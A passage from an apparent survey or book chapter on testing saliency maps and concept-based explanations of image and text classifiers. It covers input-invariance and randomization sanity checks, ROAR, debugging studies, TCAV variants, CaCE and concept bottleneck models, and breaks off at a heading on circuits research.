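In the caption experiment, people were about as confident when they misread saliency maps as when they read them correctly. Kim and other researchers at Google Brain looked for ways to test the maps without relying on people's impressions. They made some changes that should alter a map and others that should not, then checked whether the map changed.

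### The constant shift

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 0 for black pixels and 1 for white ones. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network to compensate. Shifting the input by m adds w · m to the sum in each first-layer neuron, so they changed the neuron's bias from b to b − w · m. The second network therefore has the same activations, outputs and gradients as the first for every picture. They argued that a reliable saliency method should give both networks the same explanation, a requirement they called input invariance.

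Suppose a network has one pixel, x, and computes the logit 2x, so a pixel value of 0.75 gives a logit of 1.5. Subtracting 1 from the pixel makes it −0.25, and a second network with an added bias of 2 still gives a logit of 1.5. The gradient passes the test because it is 2 in both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input fails because it gives 1.5 for the first network and −0.5 for the second.

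Integrated gradients passes with a black baseline, which is 0 in the first network and −1 in the second. It fails with a baseline of zero, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. SmoothGrad gets the same result as the method it averages.

Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. The predictions stayed the same, but the checkerboard appeared in the maps for every integrated gradients baseline they tried. They designed another shift to put a hand-drawn cat into a map.

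Shifting the input is a bigger problem for gradient times input than for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients uses only the difference between input and baseline, so applying the same shift to the baseline restores the original attributions. Users therefore need to consider how the data was preprocessed when they choose a baseline.

### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided Backpropagation, one of two other popular methods that became central to the debate, changes how gradients travel back through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes a value back whenever the neuron was active, and Guided Backpropagation also sets negative values to zero. If 3 and −2 arrive at two active neurons, ordinary backpropagation passes on both, while Guided Backpropagation passes on 3 and 0. The resulting maps have clean outlines, but they no longer measure how the logit responds to each pixel.

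Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, in which each channel detects one pattern across a grid of positions. For each channel k, it averages the gradient of the class logit over the grid to get a weight αₖ. The map is

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ),

where Aᵏ is the grid of activations for channel k. Suppose there are two positions and two channels. Channel 1 has activations (4, 0) and weight 0.5, and channel 2 has activations (1, 3) and weight −1. The weighted sum is (1, −3), so the map is (1, 0) and highlights only the first position. Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the grid is. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

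### Randomizing weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. Their model parameter test replaced trained weights with random ones. The cascading version started at the output and randomized one more block of layers at each step until all the weights were random, which took 17 steps for Inception V3. The layer-by-layer version randomized a single layer and kept all the others as trained.

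For their data test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it was more than 95% accurate on the shuffled labels. The network had to memorize these labels, so it did no better than chance on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same map for a scan as one trained on the true diagnoses, the map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

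The researchers measured the similarity between two maps in several ways. Spearman rank correlation compares how the maps rank the pixels, and they calculated it for both the signed attributions and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the maps, and another measure compares the directions of the maps' edges.

| Method | Map after randomizing the weights | Result |
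|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Clearly different | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Clearly different | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost the same | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost the same | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Looks similar, but the signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Mixed |

In the data test, the maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could find them plausible. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the digit's shape was still easy to see.

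Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps for Inception V3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. The two looked very similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network recognized the bird, although the outline comes from the photograph.

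### Why the photograph shows through

For gradient times input, the reason is mostly arithmetic. In this example, the gradients of the trained and random networks are unrelated.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 4 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Product, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
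| Product, random network | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.5 |

In both maps, black pixels get zero and the brightest pixel gets the largest score. The maps look alike if a program draws absolute values, because that hides the sign of pixel 4, the only clear difference between them. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the input.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients, had raised this point before the full paper appeared. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had found that explanations for trained and random networks were similar. Sundararajan and Taly's short reply, *A Note about*, attributed the similarity to two choices in the analysis: ignoring signs and counting black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST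 picture are black, and two otherwise random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 even when they share zeros in only half their entries.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The input alone produces a correlation of about this size, since multiplying one picture by two random vectors gave an average of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero. The total attribution also shrank toward zero as they randomized the network, but this isn't visible in ordinary heat maps because programs rescale each map to the same range. They did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy, and they agreed that researchers needed to draw the maps more carefully.

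The full paper reported signed and unsigned results separately, so the two sides largely agree on the numbers. Integrated gradients responds to the weights, but people looking at a typical heat map may not notice.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested whether multiplying by the input explains why some saliency maps change little when a network's layers are randomized. Without the multiplication, integrated gradients maps for an image network looked random after they randomized a few layers, and the maps' structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals was about half as high as with it. For a language model that classified the sentiment of sentences, randomization changed the attributions with or without the multiplication, because each word has many embedding values, and adding up their positive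 and negative attributions cancels much of the input's influence. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

Plain gradient maps show edges even though they are not multiplied by the input. To explain why, Adebayo and colleagues studied a network that sums the ReLU outputs of a single convolutional layer. The gradient at each pixel depends on which ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the weights are random.

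Guided Backpropagation fails for another reason. According to *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the methods that barely respond to the upper layers modify the backward pass and add up positive contributions. The paper cites a proof from *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that the backward calculation in such methods converges to a rank-1 matrix. This matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the upper layers can change the map's strength but hardly its pattern.

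### Remove and retrain

A map can pass the randomization tests and still highlight the wrong pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this more directly by removing the pixels that each method ranked highest. Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Use a saliency method to rank the pixels in every training and test picture.
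2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

Retraining addresses the objection that altered photographs look unlike the training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, an existing network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the fall happened because the photographs were unfamiliar, not because information was lost.

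They also tried the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless inputs first. When they removed those inputs without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began to remove the informative inputs.

The main experiments used ResNet-50 and three photo datasets, with five networks for each condition. The table shows the percent accuracy after 90% of the pixels were replaced.

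| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad, with gradients | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

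The three basic methods did worse than random rankings, except that Guided Backpropagation was slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were missing. Ordinary SmoothGrad was often worse still, leaving accuracy on Food 101 at 83.1%, almost as high as with intact pictures. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps, did far better than random. The two are closely related, since the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average.

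Some of the poor results come from ranking pixels by signed values, which puts those with large negative attributions last even though they may strongly affect the network's output. Squaring the values in a single map made the basic methods slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared produced a much larger gain, which Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain.

ROAR also has weaknesses. It measures a new network, which can learn to use information that the original ignored. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can give the new network clues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the benchmark favours blurry maps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove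 whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels, so part of the large gap between the two groups may come from this bias. The result for the basic methods is still a reason not to assume that their brightest pixels are the most informative.

### Can explanations help people find faults?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, gave networks known faults and checked whether 15 attribution methods revealed them. For one fault, they trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could tell empty sky from empty forest with 97% accuracy. The attribution maps highlighted the backgrounds.

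The methods' scores depended heavily on the definition of a correct map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal one that covered only the background. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had performed best in ROAR, had SSIM scores of 0.06 and 0.08, while the other 13 methods scored 0.44 to 0.70. With a looser definition, the same two had the highest scores.

Other faults were harder to detect from the maps. The researchers mislabeled 10% of the training images, but the maps for those images looked much the same as with the correct labels (structural similarity, or SSIM, of 0.73 to 0.99). When they reset the upper layers of a network, Guided Backpropagation and several related methods produced almost unchanged maps.

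"Debugging Tests for Model Explanations" (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They firmly rejected models with wrong labels or reset weights, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. For a model that relied on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the map highlighted an unexpected area, yet the median ratings were 2 or 3 and some people still recommended it. Participants might rely more on the maps if they could not judge the predictions themselves.

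In that study, the researchers knew which fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not know. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the signal to images from other classes made it choose the class trained with it more than 85% of the time.

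When the researchers showed a flawed network pictures with a tag, the maps usually highlighted the tag. Guided Backpropagation did this best, although it had failed the randomization tests. But the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation, also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it. This fits the comparison with an edge detector, since a tag has sharp edges whether or not it affects the prediction. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

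TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur. Its scores for flawed and normal networks did not differ significantly when the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts.

In another study, 200 participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. The researchers told only some of them which false signals to look for. The table shows median ratings.

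| Explanation | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told | Normal model, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had TCAV scores and knew about the signals rejected the flawed model. The explanations made the others more doubtful, but not enough to reject it. This is some of the best evidence for TCAV in practice, but it depends on someone already suspecting the right concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown correlations.

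### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task can decide the result of a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, in which case the two maps would be similar even if the saliency method worked perfectly.

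They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another the added shape. In another, they joined two ImageNet photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave different maps for random ones, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

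These examples disprove the broad claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network, but they do not show that it is reliable on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model but doubt that the tests can distinguish good methods from bad ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three object detectors and found that the scores depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. They judged the changes by eye on 15 detections. Guided Backpropagation did well on one detector because that network has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the ordinary gradient. On another, a checkerboard pattern in the maps raised the SSIM even though the pattern had moved.

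The most detailed criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Five of the six authors had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which often does poorly in these tests. The tests' results conflicted with those of another evaluation, in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of photographs. In that evaluation, Guided Backpropagation and versions of their own method identified influential regions better than gradients or integrated gradients did.

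Their first explanation concerns SSIM. For patches A and B of two maps, it is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the second factor. A method that outputs random numbers therefore gets a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

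The second explanation is that randomizing from the output down leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, changing the layers above can't make it affect the output, so an accurate map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the layers above them are randomized. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. The chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer in such a network, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should not have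 changed much.

They suggest that randomizing from the input up might avoid some of these problems. They also acknowledge that blurring parts of a photograph is an imperfect test, because it produces unnatural images and the results depend on how researchers alter them.

### What the tests prove and how researchers use them

Binder and colleagues do not dispute that explanations should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This is sensible because passing proves very little. Random noise passes, and so does the plain gradient, which can miss a feature entirely when the output is saturated.

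Failing a sanity check is more informative than passing one, but the result applies to a particular network, dataset and measure. If a saliency map stays the same after someone accidentally resets the upper layers of an ImageNet classifier, it cannot reveal that error, though it may still contain accurate information about the layers below. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that maps from methods like Guided Backpropagation show which input information the network uses, rather than scoring each pixel.

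The tests have become a routine part of evaluating new methods. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes layers cumulatively from the top, cumulatively from the bottom, and one at a time. It reports that in both cumulative tests the maps lose their structure once the first layer is randomized. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, includes among its measures a faster version that randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists failed sanity checks as a typical problem of methods that modify backpropagation, with Guided Backpropagation as its example. ROAR is also still widely used, according to the version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* prepared for a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

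## Concept methods after TCAV, 2019–2026

TCAV exposed the hospital tag in Adebayo and colleagues' X-rays only when someone thought to test for it. A set of high-scoring concepts may also explain only part of a prediction, a high score may come from a correlated concept, and a doctor who finds an error cannot use TCAV to correct it. Been Kim co-wrote a paper on each of these three problems in 2019 and 2020.

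### Finding concepts automatically

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) extracted the concepts from the photographs themselves. Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), has four steps:

1. Take about 50 photographs of a class and divide each into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size and record its activations in a late layer.
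3. Cluster the segments by their activations and discard those far from the centre of their cluster. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept.
4. Calculate a TCAV score for each cluster, with its segments as the concept examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. Lettering was important for classifying police vans, but asphalt was not. The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, which someone choosing concepts in advance might have missed by testing only the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

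People found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

The concepts also affected the network's predictions. With only the top five, the network recovered about 80% of its original accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. In another test, the researchers pasted pieces of a class's top four concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network still chose the right class more than 80% of the time, so it apparently did not need the animal's shape.

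*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) objects to deletion tests like this one because replacing a concept with grey pixels produces unnatural images. ACE also finds only concepts that fit in a segment, so it misses properties such as symmetry, and its ranking has the same weaknesses as the TCAV score.

### Measuring whether the concepts are enough

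Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how much of a network's accuracy survives if it receives only the concepts. Their completeness score is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients. To calculate it, they take the dot product of each image patch's activations with each concept vector and set low values to zero. They train a small network to turn these numbers back into activations, pass the result through the rest of the original network and measure its accuracy. The score is

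η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

Suppose a network sorts photographs into 50 classes with 90% accuracy, and the concepts alone give 75%. Guessing gives 2%, so η = 73/88, or about 0.83.

The completeness score can detect combinations of concepts that TCAV misses. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, using the formula c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂. The derivative with respect to c₁ is 1 − 2c₂, which is positive when the second concept is absent and negative when it is present. If the two cases are equally common, the TCAV score is 0.5, the same as for a concept with no consistent effect. Knowing only one of the concepts does not help predict the output, so the completeness score is 0 for either concept alone and 1 for both together.

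Yeh and colleagues divided the credit among the concepts using the Shapley value, with the concepts as players and η as the payoff. They called the result ConceptSHAP. In the example, each concept gets ½.

They also used completeness to discover concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the concept vectors and the small network together by gradient descent, so that the original network recovers the correct labels. An extra term rewards vectors that are close to their nearest image patches and far from each other, which makes the concepts easier to recognize.

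On artificial images where only five of 15 shapes mattered, people identified all five from the nearest patches, compared with an average of three for ACE, though only eight people judged each method. For a classifier of film reviews, four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97. One concept consisted of harsh criticism, and adding its phrases to reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.52 to 0.10, which is direct evidence that the phrases affect the output. The completeness score is weaker evidence, because the small network is trained to recover accuracy and might itself account for much of the score.

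### From correlation to cause

To separate a concept's effect from its correlations, Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect, or CaCE, as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present without changing the others. Simply comparing photographs with and without cars would give a different answer if cars often appear next to bicycles.

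It is hard to add a concept like "male" to a photograph by hand, so the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that can generate images from short random vectors, to take a class label and a concept label as well. They generated pairs of images from the same vector and class label, changing only the concept label, and averaged the difference in the classifier's output over many pairs.

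They tested this on images they could edit exactly, so they knew the true effect. The table shows results for the colour of bars and for an object pasted into pictures of bathrooms and showers.

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Estimated effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
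| Object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The TCAV score uses a different scale, on which 0.5 is neutral, so the columns are not directly comparable. Still, the score was well above 0.5 for a colour that had no effect.

The estimates depend on the generator. When Goyal and colleagues started from existing images and generated only the altered copy, the estimated effect in the second row was 0.30 instead of 0.58. A generator trained on biased photographs can also learn the bias and add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. CaCE therefore avoids the need for a pure concept vector but requires a generator that changes one concept at a time.

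### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), from Stanford and Google Research, built the concepts into the network. People label the training images with k concepts as well as the correct answer. The developers then resize one layer to k neurons and train each neuron to predict one concept. The upper part of the network predicts the answer from these k neurons' outputs alone.

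Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train such a model. An independent model trains the upper part on the true concept labels, while a sequential model trains it on the lower part's predictions. A joint model trains both parts together to minimize

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts,

where a larger λ gives more weight to the concepts.

They tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray errors are root mean square errors, and arthritis severity runs from 0 to 3. The standard network has no concept layer, so they used linear probes to predict the concepts.

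| Model | Severity error | Concept error, X-rays | Species error | Concept error, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on X-rays. The probes predicted concepts much less accurately than the bottleneck models did, which is a reason to train a network on the concepts if developers know them in advance.

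Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting just two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model benefited most when they corrected all ten, probably because its upper part was trained on true labels. Corrections also helped on the bird task, although a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes.

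The figures for birds are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and the labels assume that all birds of a species share the same attributes. No radiologists used the X-ray model. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that the benefit of correcting concepts varies considerably with the concepts chosen, the effort needed to correct them, the training method and the data.

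Koh and colleagues also gave each bird species its own type of background, then changed which background went with which species for the test. The standard model's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

#### Leakage

A neuron in the bottleneck can carry more information than its label suggests. Suppose two species both have black wings, but the "black wing" neuron outputs 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. The upper part can use the difference to tell the species apart. If a user corrects both values to 1, that information disappears and the prediction may get worse. Koh and colleagues saw a similar result in an X-ray model with a very small λ, where correcting the concepts increased the error slightly.

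*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts can increase the error in ordinary bottleneck models and attributes this to leakage, meaning that the concept layer carries information beyond the concepts themselves. Limiting this extra information made corrections more effective. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) recommends also entering wrong concept values, since a model that relies on its concepts should then become less accurate. Predicting the concepts accurately therefore isn't enough to show that a model uses them as intended.

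Labelling is another burden. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods that need only a small labelled dataset to convert a layer of an existing network into a bottleneck. Other variants represent correlations between concepts and use them when a person makes a correction.

### What a concept vector depends on

Most of these methods still need labelled examples of each concept, known as a probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023) that different probe datasets can give very different explanations of the same network. Concepts were also often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. For example, if a network recognizes bathrooms more reliably than towels, it probably doesn't recognize bathrooms mainly by their towels. In their tests with people, explanations became much less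 useful beyond 32 concepts, and the bird model has 112 attributes.

The examples can also be manipulated. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2023) shows that slight changes to the concept pictures can make an irrelevant concept appear important in TCAV's results or hide a relevant one. An auditor should therefore not rely on examples that the developer provides.

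Nicolson and colleagues studied whether concept vectors from different layers are consistent. They call two vectors consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations always adds exactly the second to the later layer's. A ReLU can make this impossible. Suppose the later layer computes ReLU(a − 1) from an activation a. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output from 1 to 2, but adding 1 to an activation of 0 leaves the output at 0. No single vector in the later layer describes both changes, so TCAV scores for different layers can differ without either being wrong. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

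A vector can also depend on where the concept appears. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". Researchers can use this by training separate vectors for left and right and checking whether a class responds to both in the same way.

Nicolson and colleagues also studied entanglement, in which one vector represents several correlated concepts. They suggest comparing the vectors of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense. When they applied this check to a published use of concept vectors for skin cancer, they found that entanglement made the explanations uninterpretable. The choice of pictures without the concept also strongly affected what the vectors meant.

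### More stable and cheaper scores

TCAV counts only whether each photograph's sensitivity is positive, so its scores can stay unstable when sensitivities are near zero. Schnoor and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no count with a smooth score, α-TCAV:

score = average of Φ(κS/τ),

where S is a photograph's sensitivity, τ is the amount by which S typically varies when researchers retrain the vector on new examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The constant κ controls how steeply it rises.

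With τ = 0.1 and κ = 1, a sensitivity of 0.3 scores 0.999 and one of 0.02 scores 0.58, whereas TCAV counts both as 1. If the second sensitivity shifts to −0.02, its score falls to 0.42, while its TCAV count falls to 0. Under the researchers' statistical assumptions, a photograph's score when κ = 1 is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive.

Kim and colleagues handled unstable scores by training many vectors and averaging the results. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend training one vector on all the examples. They prove that, for a suitable κ, this gives the same average score as the older procedure with no more variance. A photograph with a gradient of zero now scores ½, which distinguishes a concept with no effect from one that always lowers the logit. However, the smoother score does not correct a vector that represents the wrong concept.

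In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) tried to make TCAV faster. In the last layer before the logits, a class's logit is w · a + b, so its gradient is w for every photograph. The sensitivity is then always w · v, which means the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. One dot product gives this score, without running the network on every photograph. The researchers proposed using it as an approximation for the few layers before the last one, and measured running times 12.5% to 31.9% shorter.

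The approximation often works. Aslam and colleagues defined the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference in their TCAV scores. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the last, but it fell to 0.66 two layers back for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and it was 0.20 in the nearest layer for a DenseNet trained on faces.

They also found that much of the instability comes from how the vector is trained. Taking the difference between the average activations of the two sets of examples usually gave steadier scores than training a support vector machine, a linear classifier that depends mainly on the examples nearest its boundary. On ImageNet, though, the support vector machine gave better agreement between layers, so the steadier vector may not always be better.

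### Testing explanations against known answers

Kumar and Ahuja tested whether explanations built from automatically discovered concepts can reproduce a network's output. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts each class's logit by multiplying each concept's score for an image by that concept's stated importance and adding up the products. For example, if a wheel scores 2 with importance 3 and a logo scores 1 with importance 4, the predicted logit is 10. If the network's logit is 13, the error is 3. SURF also compares the resulting probabilities for all classes with the network's, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error.

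They first checked the measures themselves. A copy of the network's last layer is a perfect explanation, so its error should be zero, and random concepts should have a much larger error. The table shows the error in the probabilities for SURF, Yeh and colleagues' completeness measure, and the measure used with ICE, another method for discovering concepts.

| Explanation | Completeness measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
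|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right concepts, random importances | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The completeness measure scored random concepts higher than the perfect explanation. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the measure's small added network with a different objective, the measure gave all three explanations the same poor score. This confirms that the added network can distort the result. ICE's measure did not detect random importances because it does not use importances.

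They then used SURF to test seven methods on an image classifier, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, did best, with an error of 0.20, compared with 0.88 for ConceptSHAP. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only photographs of that class, so they predict that class's logit poorly for other photographs.

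The result is a good reason not to judge an explanation by how convincing its pictures look. But SURF puts ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage, because ConceptSHAP's importances divide accuracy among concepts and were never meant to serve as weights for logits. SURF also works only for the last layer, so it shows whether an explanation matches the final step of the calculation, but not whether it describes the earlier steps. Kumar and Ahuja did not test TCAV or ACE.

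A more direct test of TCAV uses networks trained to rely on a known concept. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four signs that doctors use to diagnose melanoma. They paired the training images so that the other signs were almost equally common in images with and without the target sign. TCAV identified the right sign for 11 of the 16 classifiers. An audit based on the same idea as CaCE, but using a modern image generator, identified it for all 16. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the correlation between the audit's results was 0.88, compared with 0.32 for TCAV.

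The generator still did not isolate the concepts. Increasing "pigmentation" raised another sign, a blue-whitish veil, even more than it raised pigmentation. The audit had also failed an earlier test, in which the control classifier for the veil had learned correlated signs. Because classifiers trained on shuffled labels sometimes gave statistically significant responses, Rahman and colleagues used them as a baseline. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one large dataset. After adjusting for scale, the effect was about four times as large as in the shuffled-label classifiers. Because the generator changes several signs at once, this result shows that the classifiers respond to the whole change in appearance, but not that they respond to pigmentation alone.

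## Circuits research and how it differs, 2018–2023

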